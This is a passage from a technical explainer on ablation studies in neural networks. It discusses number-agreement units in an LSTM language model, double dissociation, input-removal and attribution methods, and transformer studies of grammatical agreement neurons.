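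Jonas and Kording also doubt that their game-specific effects would carry over to other games. For a language model, we can check this by testing the ablation on new kinds of sentence. Unit 776 passes this check because ablating it also lowers accuracy on the corpus sentences, but the evidence for unit 988 comes from the constructed sentences.

### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists faced the same problem earlier, when studying brain damage. If a patient can do one task but not another, the second may simply be harder. Psychologists therefore look for a pair of patients with opposite deficits, called a double dissociation. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* gives an example from reading. One patient read regular words and invented words perfectly but only 47% of irregular words, such as "pint". Another read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest invented ones.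 Many psychologists concluded that the brain has one system for the rules of pronunciation and another for known words.

Units 776 and 988 form a double dissociation. The table shows accuracy on NounPP sentences in which the two nouns differ in number. Where Lakretz and colleagues report only that accuracy dropped by less than 10%, the table shows the lowest accuracy consistent with that report.

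| | "the boys near the car greet" | "the boy near the cars greets" |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 92.0% | 87.2% |
| Without 776 | 48.0% | above 77% |
| Without 988 | above 82% | 54.2% |

This excludes the explanation that one kind of sentence is simply more fragile, because each kind survives the ablation that ruins the other.

Some apparent double dissociations come from damage to a single system. For example, light damage might leave one patient at 80% on task 1 and 60% on task 2, while heavier damage to the same system leaves another at 20% and 40%. Each patient is better at a different task, but the second does worse than the first on both, so the severity of the damage can explain both patients' results. Bullinaria calls this a resource artefact. The results in the table rule it out for the LSTM, since neither ablation does more harm than the other on both kinds of sentence.

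Chance can also produce what looks like a double dissociation. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with only one route and one mechanism, in which these apparent dissociations are the two tails of a bell curve. If random damage affects two tasks equally on average, some damaged copies will still do unusually badly on the first task and others on the second. A researcher who reports only these extremes will seem to have found two mechanisms. This mistake is easy to make when testing 1,300 units, but chance is unlikely to explain the effects of units 776 and 988. If it did, other units should have had effects nearly as large, because the tail of a bell curve thins out gradually. None did on these sentences, and the top unit in each Italian network also had a far larger effect than the rest.

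The most instructive counterexample is a network by Plaut (1995), which Bullinaria describes. It learned to read 40 words by converting letters into meanings and meanings into sounds. A group of "clean-up" units, connected in both directions to the units for meaning, corrected imperfect meanings. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words. Removing connections from the letters to the first hidden layer mainly harmed abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units mainly harmed concrete words. Two patients had shown the same pattern. One read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete words, and the other read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete words.

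Both parts of Plaut's network process every word, so neither is a system for abstract or concrete words. Concrete words have richer meanings and so make more use of the clean-up units, while abstract words depend more on the direct connections. This difference in degree is enough for a double dissociation.

Bullinaria thinks the disagreement is mostly about the word "module". Plaut damaged two places with different roles, and someone could call these places modules. Bullinaria claims that when a single large pool of units shares all the work, random damage produces deficits in one direction only, as long as the two kinds of item differ in just one respect, such as how regular they are. If they also differ in how common they are, even such a network can show a strong double dissociation, between common irregular items and rare regular ones. In small networks, one unit can contribute so much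 to an output that it acts as a module, and removing it has erratic effects. In Bullinaria's simulations with 30 hidden units, many single contributions to an output were larger than the sum of all contributions to it, which is possible because contributions of opposite sign partly cancel. With 100 hidden units, very few were that large.

Bullinaria treats this as an artefact of small models that researchers should avoid. The LSTM has 1,300 units, far more than these simulations had, and training still gave single units such influence over agreement. The network here is the object of study, not a scaled-down model of a brain, so the influence of single units is the finding.

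Nick Chater concludes that double dissociations can't reliably uncover structure in general, and that each case needs to be judged on its merits with other evidence. In the LSTM, the double dissociation alone doesn't show that the units carry information about number. A network with two constant units like k, one supporting the plural signal and the other the singular signal, would also show a perfect double dissociation, though neither unit would carry any such information.

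### What would justify the name "number unit"?

Leavitt and Morcos argue in their paper on falsifiability that a strong claim about a unit should predict how a specific change to it will alter a specific part of the output. Their example of good practice is a study of image generators in which changing certain sets of units controlled whether windows or people appeared in the picture. Showing only that the units are active when a picture contains windows would have been much weaker evidence.

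Steering the output in this way is not conclusive by itself, because it also works with k, which does not carry number. If an experimenter sets k to 2 after a singular subject, the plural signal becomes ReLU(0 + 2 − 1) = 1, and the network picks a plural verb. The test is much more informative if the experimenter uses only values that the unit takes in ordinary sentences. For k, the only such value is 1, so nothing changes. For a unit that does carry number, swapping in its value from a matching sentence whose subject has the other number should push the verb towards the other form.

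The original ablation already comes close to this test in one direction, because zero is roughly unit 776's natural value after a singular subject. Setting the unit to zero after a plural subject switches at least 44% of the sentences from the right verb to the wrong one. The same reasoning applies to unit 988, with singular and plural swapped. Using zero therefore strengthens the case that these units carry number, although it makes the size of the effect harder to interpret.

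The opposite change would be to give unit 776 its plural value after a singular subject. De Cao and colleagues did something similar when they reversed the network's choices, but they changed unit 776 together with other units, so their result doesn't show what unit 776 can do alone.

Other evidence narrows down the remaining explanations for the drop in accuracy without unit 776.

| Alternative explanation | Evidence against it |
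|---|---|
| Any damage would have this effect | No other unit had a comparable effect on these sentences |
| The unit only supplies a constant | Its recorded activity depends on the subject's number |
| It stores number but does not affect the verb directly | Its weights to singular and plural verb forms have opposite signs |
| It stores the number of the first noun, whether or not that is the subject | Only indirect evidence, from recordings of the Italian network |
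| It also has functions unrelated to number | None from tests on ordinary text |

The name "number unit" is therefore justified if it means only that the unit carries the subject's number to the verb in the constructions tested. The unit may also have other functions. Unit 776 does not perform agreement on its own, because agreement also depends on whatever detects the subject's number and controls the unit's gates.

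By the same standard, the name "syntax unit" is less well supported, since most of those units had activity that was not easy to interpret and unit 1150 has no reported ablation effect of its own. For the ten short-range number units, support for the name is intermediate, because their activity and weights both fit it but the evidence that the network relies on them comes only from ablating the whole group.

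## How does removing parts of the input relate to removing units?

Researchers also remove words from sentences, or patches from images, to find out what a model's output depends on. This method, called feature removal, resembles ablation in that the experimenter takes something away, runs the model again and compares the results, and it shares several of ablation's weaknesses. But erasing a word tests whether the model uses that word through any part of the network, while ablating a unit tests only that unit and doesn't show what information passes through it. An experimenter can combine the two methods by changing a word, recording one unit's new activation, and then running the model on the original sentence with only that activation substituted.

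### One formula for words, vector dimensions and units

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied a single measure of importance at three levels: whole words, hidden units, and the dimensions of word vectors, which are the lists of numbers that represent words in a network's input. The measure uses the loss S = −log P(correct label), which is small when the prediction is good. For a component d,

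    importance(d) = average over examples of  (S without d − S) / S

(The paper writes the subtraction in the opposite order, but harm is positive in its tables, as it is here.) Li and colleagues erase a dimension by setting it to zero.

Suppose erasing a component lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.8 to 0.4. The loss rises from 0.22 to 0.92, and dividing this rise by the intact loss gives an importance of about 3.1. A fall from 0.99 to 0.90 gives about 9.5, even though the model's answer stays the same. The division makes the measure very sensitive when the intact model was nearly certain of the correct label.

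Li and colleagues trained small networks with two hidden layers of 50 units on tasks such as labelling parts of speech. Importance was generally lower and more evenly spread in the higher layers than in the input, so the final decision depended less on any one unit in those layers. This pattern doesn't always hold, since both units with exceptional ablation effects in the LSTM language model are in the top layer.

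For whole words, Li and colleagues compared three classifiers that judge the sentiment of film reviews. "Masterpiece" scored 3.3 in a plain recurrent network, 32 in an LSTM and 104 in an LSTM that reads in both directions. They suggest that the gates help LSTMs focus on words that express sentiment. That may be right, but this formula also gives higher scores to a model that is more confident when it is correct.

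Erasing some words improved the prediction. The bidirectional LSTM misclassified the positive review "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", and erasing "skip" lowered its loss by 83%. In a negative review that calls a film flat but praises a "revelatory" performance, erasing "revelatory" lowered the loss by 90%. Mistakes like these are easy to understand from the erased word, since "skip" usually signals a bad film. A unit can also have a negative ablation effect, but learning what went wrong would require further study of the unit.

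Li and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to search for the fewest words whose removal changes a model's decision. With the same aim, De Cao and colleagues later searched for a few LSTM units that reverse the choice of verb.

### Three choices behind every removal

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 methods for explaining models differ only in how they make three choices.

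1. How to remove a feature. Most models need a value for every input, so the experimenter has to write something in its place, such as zero, a default colour or a value from another example. Covert and colleagues count a feature as fully removed only if its original value no longer affects the result. Blurring part of an image fails this test, because a large object such as a mountain is still visible.
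2. Which behaviour to measure. This could be the model's prediction for one input, its loss on that input, or its loss over a whole dataset.
3. How to summarise each feature's influence. Options include removing features one at a time, adding each one to an empty input, calculating Shapley values, and finding a small set that matters most.

Let u(S) be the measured behaviour when only the features in S are present, and let D be the full set. Removing features one at a time gives feature i the score

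    u(D) − u(D without i)

which is the same subtraction that defines an ablation effect. The occlusion test for images, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced in 2014, uses this score. It covers one patch of an image at a time and records how much the classifier's output changes. The sweep by Lakretz and colleagues fits the same description.

| | Occlusion test | LSTM sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Part removed | A patch of an image | A hidden unit |
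| Value written | Zero | Zero |
| Behaviour measured | Prediction for one image | Accuracy on the sentences in a condition |
| Summary | One at a time | One at a time |

Only the behaviour differs, and that difference is easy to remove. Recording the lead of "greet" over "greets" in a single sentence would turn the sweep into an occlusion test on units. Formally, everything after a given layer is a function whose inputs are that layer's activations, so a unit is a feature of that function. (In an LSTM this is less tidy, because a unit's output at one word affects the other units at the next.)

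Removing inputs and removing units therefore fail in the same ways. Covert and colleagues explained how a network recognised a handwritten four. The empty space at the top matters because a nine would have a stroke there, but those pixels are already zero, so replacing them with zero changes nothing and they get no credit. Unit 776 is likewise close to zero after a singular subject, so zeroing it changes almost nothing, even if the network uses that low value as information. Removing one feature at a time can also give every member of a correlated group a score near zero when the group is important, just as the sweep missed the ten short-range number units.

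Shapley values are the usual remedy for the second problem. SHAP, a widely used method, calculates them in the same way as for units, but with input features as the players. The values add up to the difference between the prediction with all the features and the prediction with none. This guarantee doesn't extend to partial inputs. Zhang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations*, imagine a system that recommends 4 units of insulin and gives three test results weights of 1, 1 and 2. Without the third result, the remaining weights add up to 2 units, but the system might recommend 3. They prove that no method can always give simple explanations that match the model exactly and stay the same when features are removed.

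### Where the parallel breaks

The effect of erasing a word is easier to interpret than the effect of ablating a unit, because the word's meaning is already known. If erasing "boys" changes the verb, the experimenter knows that the model has lost a plural noun referring to children. To find out what the model loses without unit 776, Lakretz and colleagues had to record the unit's gates and examine its weights.

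A feature can be part of the input and still have no obvious meaning, though. Li and colleagues found that dimension 31 of one set of word vectors dominated almost every task. They could interpret it only by comparing words, which showed that its size varies with how common a word is.

The two kinds of removal also change different parts of the computation. Erasing "boys" can alter all 1,300 units of the LSTM from that word onwards. Ablating unit 776, which is in the second layer, can't alter any first-layer unit because the second layer doesn't feed back into the first. The ablation can alter other second-layer units only from the next word onwards.

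Removing a word can have a large effect even when removing any single unit does not, because many units with overlapping functions may carry the word's information. Removing a unit whose activation is constant can also have a large effect if later layers depend on it, but removing words would not reveal this because no word changes the unit's activation.

### Averaging over what the removed part could have been

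Covert and colleagues prefer to remove a feature by averaging the model's output over the values that feature is likely to have, given all the others. Their argument starts from what a classifier's output means. With every feature present, it estimates the probability of a label given those features. With some missing, it should estimate the probability given the ones that remain. If the outputs are to obey the laws of probability and match the real distribution of the data, only one rule is possible:

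    output with features missing
      = average of the model's outputs, with the missing features
        drawn from their distribution given the known ones

For "the boys near the car", removing "boys" in this way means averaging over the nouns likely to appear there, some singular and some plural. For "these boys near the car", the average would include only plural nouns, because "these" rules out singular ones. Removing the subject would therefore not remove its number, even if the model ignores "these" and gets number only from the noun.

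As a smaller example of the effect on the scores, suppose two features are always equal, both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half. The model outputs the first feature and ignores the second, and the input is (1, 1).

| Score | Missing value drawn independently | Missing value drawn given the other feature |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the first feature | 0.5 | 0 |
| Remove the second feature | 0 | 0 |
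| Shapley value of the first | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value of the second | 0 | 0.25 |

In the right-hand column, removing the only feature the model uses has no effect, because its value can be inferred from the second feature. The Shapley values give half the credit to that second feature, which the model doesn't use. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that their preferred method can make unused features look important, and that other kinds of removal may be better for studying how a model calculates its predictions.

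Li and Janson raise a related point about hidden units. They write that the other units in a layer typically determine a unit's value almost exactly, though they give no measurements to support this general claim. If they are right, averaging over the unit's likely values would put nearly the same value back, and every unit would look dispensable.

The claim is plausible for unit 776, because unit 988 alone gives a lot of information about its output. Unit 776 is active after plural subjects and close to zero after singular ones, and unit 988 does the reverse. Suppose unit 776 outputs −0.8 after plural subjects. If unit 988 is close to zero just before the verb, the subject was probably plural, so the average for unit 776 would be close to −0.8. With that average in place, the network would still choose "greet", and unit 776 would appear to do nothing, although setting it to zero lowers accuracy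 by 44 points.

It is less clear how much the remaining units reveal about the subject's number. When Lakretz and colleagues left both long-range units out of their classifier's input, its predictions matched the number of the most recent noun instead of the subject's. But they trained the classifier only on activity at the subject, so it could have missed a trace of the subject's number in some other form. A direct test would be to predict unit 776's output on new sentences from the other units in its layer, first with unit 988 included and then without it.

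Even if the prediction were perfect, this wouldn't distinguish units from inputs, because inputs can be just as redundant. When Covert and colleagues removed single pixels from images of handwritten digits, using an approximation to their preferred average, the effect on the model was negligible. They attributed this to strong correlations between pixels.

The stronger reason not to use this average for units is that it estimates what the model should predict when a value is missing. That is useful for a doctor, who may really be missing a test result, but unit 776 always has a value when the network runs normally. The experimenter wants to know what the network does with that value, and replacing it with a best guess hides this.

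### Unnatural inputs and retraining

Replacing part of an input without regard to the rest can produce a strange input. A word vector of all zeros doesn't represent any English word, and a photograph with a black square may resemble nothing the classifier saw in training. The model may then do badly because the input is strange, rather than because it needed the missing part.

Researchers who remove inputs can reduce this problem in several ways. They can fill the gap with plausible content from a generative model, train the original model with features missing at random, much as dropout does with units, or train a second model to imitate the first even when features are missing. Covert and colleagues used an income dataset with only 12 features, so they could train a separate model for every subset of features. They used the explanations from these models as the standard for comparing methods,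 and the explanations from the imitating model came closest on average.

Li and Janson argue that, for units, it makes little sense to insist on natural combinations of activations. If the other units nearly determine each unit's value, almost any change to one unit produces a combination the network has never encountered. Some of these combinations are harmless because later layers treat the old and new values alike. Even a natural combination can insert false information if it belongs to a different input.

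Retraining avoids strange inputs, but it changes what the experiment measures. When Li and colleagues removed dimension 31 from the word vectors and retrained the networks, dimension 26 became dominant. When they removed both and retrained, importance spread across most of the remaining dimensions, and performance didn't drop. The original networks relied heavily on dimension 31, but the tasks didn't require it. Covert and colleagues make the same distinction. Training a new model without some features measures how much information the remaining features contain, but the original model may not use that information.

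That is still useful to know about an input feature, but it hardly makes sense to remove a unit before training, because the units of a layer are interchangeable at that stage. Training the LSTM without unit 776 just means training a network with 649 units in its second layer, so we would learn nothing about unit 776 in particular. It is more informative to remove the unit from the trained network and then continue training, as Meyes and colleagues did with filters.

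The choice of removal method also affects tests of the explanations. Covert and colleagues ranked the pixels of 100 digits by importance, deleted the most important first, and measured the model's loss. A higher loss meant a better ranking. Both rankings in the table use Shapley values.

| How the test deletes pixels | Ranking based on zeros | Ranking based on the imitating model |
|---|---|---|
| Sets them to zero | 10.29 | 4.44 |
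| Uses the imitating model | 0.47 | 3.15 |

Each pixel ranking outperforms the others when the test removes pixels in the same way as the method that produced the ranking. A zero-ablation test of a new measure of unit importance is probably biased in the same way, towards measures that also compare units with zero.

### One sentence, three interventions

After "the boys near the car", the network should prefer "greet" to "greets". The numbers in this example are invented, and it assumes that the units' contributions simply add up. Unit 776 adds 2 to the lead of "greet" over "greets" when the subject is plural and nothing when it is singular. Unit 988 adds nothing when the subject is plural and −2 when it is singular. All the other units together add −0.5 because they respond to the singular noun "car".

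| Intervention | 776 | 988 | Others | Lead of "greet" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Erase "boys" | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Set unit 776 to zero | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Change "boys" to "boy" | 0 | −2 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Change "boys" to "boy", but carry over only unit 776's value | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Erasing "boys" removes its number, its meaning and the subject itself. The network may then treat "car" as the subject, which would explain why unit 988 partly switches on in the table. The lead falls by 3, but it isn't clear how much of that drop comes from losing the number. A more selective way to erase number is to replace "boys" with the midpoint between the vectors for "boy" and "boys", which Lu and colleagues used as their number-neutral starting point. This keeps most of the noun's meaning, but as they note, the midpoint usually isn't the vector of any real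 word.

Setting unit 776 to zero lowers the lead by 2, but so would ablating a constant unit that supports plural verbs in every sentence.

The last intervention, counterfactual ablation, sets unit 776 to the values it takes on the partner sentence "the boy near the car", while the rest of the network receives the plural subject.

In causal mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a cause among the routes it takes, the resulting change is the natural indirect effect. Let x be the original sentence and x* the changed one, let u(x) be the unit's own value on x, and let Y(x, v) be the lead of "greet" on sentence x with the unit set to v. Then:

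    total effect             =  Y(x*, u(x*)) − Y(x, u(x))  =  −2.5 − 1.5  =  −4
    natural indirect effect  =  Y(x, u(x*)) − Y(x, u(x))   =  −0.5 − 1.5  =  −2
    natural direct effect    =  Y(x*, u(x)) − Y(x, u(x))   =  −0.5 − 1.5  =  −2

The reverse experiment measures the direct effect by making the subject singular while keeping unit 776 at its value for the plural subject. The effect is "natural" because the unit is set to a value that it takes on a real sentence without intervention.

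Here the indirect and direct effects add up to the total, but only because the contributions to the lead are additive. Either intervention alone is enough to make the verb wrong, as is the full change from "boys" to "boy". If the experimenter measured accuracy instead, each of these three changes would reduce the number of correct answers by one, so the indirect and direct effects would add up to twice the total.

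The natural indirect effect combines the two kinds of removal. The change to the input determines which information is tested, and the choice of unit determines where in the network it is tested, so the effect can disagree with zero ablation in either direction. The table shows the change in the lead of "greet" on the same sentence.

| Unit | Set to zero | Natural indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| 776 | −2 | −2 |
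| 988 | 0 | −2 |
| A constant unit that adds 2 in every sentence | −2 | 0 |

Zeroing unit 776 has about the same effect as giving it the value it has after a singular subject, because that value is already about zero. Unit 988 is inactive after a plural subject, so zeroing it there does nothing, but giving it the value it has after "boy" would push the network towards "greets". The sweep couldn't detect this effect. The network relies on the constant unit, so zeroing it does matter, but swapping in its value from a subject of the other number would change little because the unit carries no information about number.

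The combined experiment still puts the network in an unnatural state, because one unit responds to "boy" while the rest respond to "boys". Like ablation, it can also miss redundant units.

### Dividing a prediction among units

Conductance is another way to connect inputs to units, and it doesn't override any activations. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, built it on integrated gradients, a method for dividing a prediction among input features. That method starts from an input that carries little information, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the real one. Along the way it adds up how strongly the output F responds to each feature. Conductance counts only the part of this response that passes through a given unit y:

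    conductance of y for input i
      = (x_i − x′_i) · average along the path of  (∂F/∂y) · (∂y/∂x_i)

Here x is the real input and x′ is the starting point. The first factor in the average is the output's sensitivity to the unit, and the second is the unit's sensitivity to the input. Summing over all the inputs gives the unit's total conductance. The totals for all the units in a layer add up to the change in output, F(x) − F(x′). Natural indirect effects need not add up to this difference.

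Averaging along the path matters because a network's response can level off. Suppose the input x moves from 0 to 1, a unit computes y = 2x, and the output is the smaller of y and 1. (Dhamdhere and colleagues print "max" here, but their numbers need the smaller value.) At x = 1, the gradient of the output with respect to y is zero, so the unit looks irrelevant. But over the first half of the path, the output rises from 0 to 1 entirely through this unit, so its conductance is 1.

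Conductance also gives credit to redundant units. Suppose two units a and b each rise from 0 to 1 with the input, and the output is a + b but can't exceed 1. Once both units reach 1, removing either leaves the output at 1, so a sweep gives both an effect of zero. Each has a conductance of 0.5, because both contributed equally until the output reached its limit. A unit that stays constant as the input changes has a conductance of zero, even if it is essential.

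Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with ablation on 100 images, using an image classifier with 5,484 filters. For each image, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance and measured how much the predicted class's score fell when they removed each one. Conductance had a correlation of 0.79 with the fall in score. A simpler measure, the filter's activation multiplied by the output's gradient, reached 0.92. They had expected ablation to favour that measure, because removing one filter at a time is much like calculating a gradient. They also tested each measure on its own top ten filters, so the two correlations aren't directly comparable. Removing filters in order of conductance changed the classifier's answer after an average of 3.7 filters, which is more direct evidence that conductance finds filters the network relies on.

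Lu and colleagues' closely related analysis of the LSTM can find units 776 and 988 influential for both singular and plural subjects, even when zeroing links each unit to only one grammatical number. The invented values above show how. Suppose that halfway between "boy" and "boys", unit 776 adds 1 to the lead of "greet" and unit 988 adds −1. Moving to "boys" changes these contributions to 2 and 0, so each unit raises the lead by 1. Unit 776 does this by becoming fully active, and unit 988 by becoming inactive.

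## What has unit ablation found in transformer language models?

Researchers usually ablate hundreds or thousands of transformer units at once, after choosing them by a method other than ablation. Removing the chosen units usually does more harm than removing random ones, though sometimes only slightly more. None of the main studies has found a single unit that matters as much for number agreement as unit 776 does in the LSTM, but the studies of large models did not look for one by ablating each unit separately. In a small transformer trained on Sudoku, single units have large and very specific effects.

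### Neurons and coordinates

A transformer keeps a running total for each word position, a long list of numbers that its components add to. Papers use "unit" and "neuron" for two different things in this design.

A feed-forward neuron sits inside a feed-forward block. It computes an activation from the running total, multiplies a fixed list of weights by that activation, and adds the result back to the total. A coordinate is one of the numbers in the running total itself, as it stands after a particular layer. (From here on, "neuron" means a feed-forward neuron unless a study uses the word differently.)

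Ablating a neuron removes only that neuron's contribution to each coordinate it writes to, whereas ablating a coordinate removes everything written to that coordinate so far. Suppose a coordinate is 0.5 after layer 10, the sum of 0.9 from one neuron and −0.4 from everything else. Setting the neuron to zero changes the coordinate to −0.4 and also changes the other coordinates the neuron writes to. Setting the coordinate itself to zero changes no other coordinate at that layer, and later layers can write to it again.

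Coordinates are also less separate than neurons. The value of coordinate 500 after layer 11 is its value after layer 10 plus what layer 11 adds, but a study that counts coordinates treats these two values as separate units. A list of the most important coordinates may therefore include the same coordinate many times.

### Why full sweeps are rare

The 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, a small model by current standards, has 28 layers with 8,192 neurons each, or 229,376 in total. A sweep with 600 sentences per condition would take

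    LSTM:       1,300 × 600  =      780,000 sentence runs
    Llama:    229,376 × 600  =  137,625,600 sentence runs

At 1,000 sentences a second, this takes 13 minutes for the LSTM and 38 hours for Llama. Testing Llama on all 18 conditions that Lakretz and colleagues used would take about four weeks. This is possible, but it covers only one task in one small model. Larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, have 1.3 to 2.5 million neurons. Ablating one neuron may also change a broad measure of loss too little to distinguish from rounding error, as Mishra found.

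Most researchers therefore choose candidates cheaply and ablate only those. One way is to compare activations on two kinds of sentence. Another is attribution patching, which estimates what would happen if a neuron took the value it has on an altered input:

    score = (activation on the original − activation on the altered input)
            × slope of the output with respect to the activation

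This method, which scores every neuron at once, is close to Mozer and Smolensky's shortcut from the 1980s. But ablating only a list of candidates can't reveal units that the selection method missed.

### Agreement units in several languages

An earlier study, *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (Mueller, Xia and Linzen, 2022), measured each unit separately. It tested XGLM, a multilingual model that predicts the next word; multilingual BERT, which fills in missing words; and separate BERT-style models for English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish. The paper counts 25,600 "neurons" in XGLM and 9,984 in each BERT model. Since 9,984 is 13 × 768, and 768 is the width of the running total, these units are coordinates of that total, not feed-forward neurons.

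They measured each unit's natural indirect effect by giving the unit the value it has when the subject's number is reversed. The effect is the relative change in the ratio of the wrong verb form's probability to the right one's. If swapping one unit's value raises this ratio from 0.20 to 0.25, the effect is 0.05/0.20 = 0.25.

The effects followed one pattern across the layers when the verb came directly after the subject and another when a phrase or clause separated them. This difference resembles the LSTM's division between short-range and long-range units. Both patterns appeared in every language tested, including Finnish, which is unrelated to the others.

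Mueller and colleagues then compared the 30 units with the largest effects for each sentence structure. In both multilingual models, different agreement structures in English shared many units. These lists shared almost no units with those that mattered for common word pairs, such as "police officer", or for plausible descriptions, such as "red apple". A model with random weights also showed almost no overlap, so the sharing comes from training.

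XGLM used significantly overlapping units across languages for all the agreement structures, while multilingual BERT mostly did not. In XGLM, two languages shared no more units for the same structure than for different ones, which suggests that the shared units handle agreement in general.

Like the search by De Cao and colleagues, these measurements show which units can push the verb towards the wrong form, but they don't show which ones the model needs.

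### Sixty-seven kinds of grammatical error

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) used zero ablation to study a much wider range of grammar. They studied seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, using sentences from BLiMP, a benchmark with 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. The sentences in each pair are almost identical, but only one is grammatical, and a model gets the pair right if it gives that one a higher probability.

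For each phenomenon, the experiment went as follows:

1. Take half of the pairs and record every coordinate after every layer at the last word of each sentence.
2. Ignore the signs of these values, so that −0.8 counts as 0.8.
3. Use a t-test, which divides a difference between two averages by its uncertainty, to compare each coordinate's size on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.
4. Select the 1% of coordinates with the highest scores, which is between 675 and 1,310 of them depending on the model.
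5. Set these to zero and measure accuracy on the other half of the pairs.

The selection was very repeatable. Running it separately on each half of the pairs produced two lists that shared 63% to 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon. The overlap expected by chance was 1%, and a control that randomly split grammatical sentences into two groups and treated one as ungrammatical also gave 1%.

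Ablating the selected units lowered accuracy by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 for a random 1% of units. The drop varied widely between models. It was 20.91 points in Gemma-3-4B and 12.72 in Mistral-7B, but only 0.76 in DeepSeek-7B, where the effects were inconsistent across phenomena. The other four models lost between 3.92 and 5.54 points. Without Gemma and Mistral, the average would be 3.9.

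How far the selected units stand out from random ones depends on how many units are ablated and what replaces them:

| Share of units ablated | Replacement | Drop, selected units | Drop, random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Zero | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| 1% | Zero | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| 5% | Zero | 15.17 | 12.72 |
| 1% | Mean | 7.88 | 5.82 |

At 5%, ablating random units already does so much harm that the choice of units hardly matters. The last row is harder to interpret because its "mean" is a single number averaged over all units in all layers. If a unit's activation is normally far from that number, replacing it can do damage whatever the unit's function, which would explain why the random units look important in that row.

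Phenomena with more repeatable lists of units did not lose more accuracy under ablation. A unit can respond reliably to an error without being needed to detect it, as the weak link between selectivity and ablation effects in image classifiers would suggest.

### Which kinds of grammar share units

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also compared the lists for all 2,211 pairs of phenomena. BLiMP sorts its phenomena into 12 categories based on linguistic theory, but most categories did not correspond to shared units in the models. The clear exceptions were the three kinds of agreement. Phenomena that test agreement between a determiner and its noun ("this boy", "these boys") shared 69% of their units on average, compared with 40% for subject-verb agreement and 23% for agreement between a word like "herself" and the person it refers to.

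The lists of units for different kinds of agreement also overlapped with each other by 15% to 23%, but with the lists for other kinds of grammar by only 6% to 8%. No unit in any model was on the lists for all 67 phenomena. The unit on the most lists, in Gemma, was on 52.

Some of this overlap may come from units that respond to any unexpected word. As a control, the researchers replaced a noun or verb with another of similar length and frequency, which made the sentence odd but left it grammatical. The units selected with these sentences had a 13% overlap with the agreement units, not far below the overlap between different kinds of agreement.

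The same tendency appeared in Russian and Chinese, though less consistently. Gemma's agreement units for English overlapped by 10% with those for Russian and by 2% with those for Chinese. Across 57 languages, those with more similar grammar shared more units for subject-verb agreement.

These overlaps show only which units respond, because each list of units was ablated only to test the phenomenon that had produced it. Showing that two kinds of agreement rely on the same units would require ablating the units for determiners and testing subject-verb agreement. Researchers have also used ablation to study influence between languages. For *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) trained bilingual models with English as the second language. The overlap between the models' English grammar neurons depended on how similar the first language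 was to English, but ablation traced the influence of a preceding first-language sentence to attention units in the late layers, not feed-forward units.

### Comparing these results with the LSTM

Taken at face value, the transformers lose far less accuracy from a much larger ablation:

| | LSTM | Seven transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Output of a memory cell | Coordinate of the running total |
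| Ablated at once | 1 of 1,300 (0.08%) | 675 to 1,310 (1%) |
| Chosen by | Ablating every unit | Response to ungrammatical sentences |
| Test | Verb form, plural subject and singular attractor | Sentence preference, 67 phenomena |
| Drop in accuracy | 44.0 points | 7.61 points on average |

The 44 points are the largest effect in the hardest condition, while the 7.61 is an average over phenomena ranging from agreement to the placement of "any". Unit 776's effect would also look small averaged over 67 phenomena, most of which have nothing to do with number. The comparison therefore doesn't show that transformers spread grammatical number more widely than LSTMs do.

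The selection method is a bigger problem for the comparison, because it would probably have missed unit 776. In the pair "the boys near the car greet the guy" and "the boys near the car greets the guy", the words before the verb are identical, so a unit that carries the subject's number to the verb has the same activation in both sentences up to that point. Comparing the two sentences therefore favours units that respond after an error has occurred. This argument doesn't apply to the BLiMP pairs that differ in an earlier word. The method also ignores the sign of the activation, so a unit that is at 0.8 in one kind of sentence and −0.8 in the other would show no difference.

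A unit that responds to a category can even interfere with the task. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained four small transformers and selected neurons that responded to particular sentence roles, such as the agent, who performs the action. Ablating the agent neurons hurt performance in the smaller models, but in the larger ones those neurons interfered with the task. Neurons selective for time expressions mattered at every size.

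To compare a modern transformer fairly with the LSTM, researchers would run the same template sentences through it, ablate its units one at a time, and score sentences with singular and plural subjects separately. This is computationally feasible for a model with a few billion parameters.

### Testing ablated neurons on other tasks

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) makes the cross-task comparison that the grammar study lacks, and on a larger scale. It uses six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of problems in which a small change reverses the answer. For example, changing "The actresses" to "The actress" changes the correct verb from "stand" to "stands".

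They ranked feed-forward neurons by attribution patching and took the top 0.1% for each task. They then ablated these neurons only while the model worked on a different task, which rules out the most obvious circularity. They replaced each neuron's activation with its value on the altered version of the problem the model was working on.

| Domain | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
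|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

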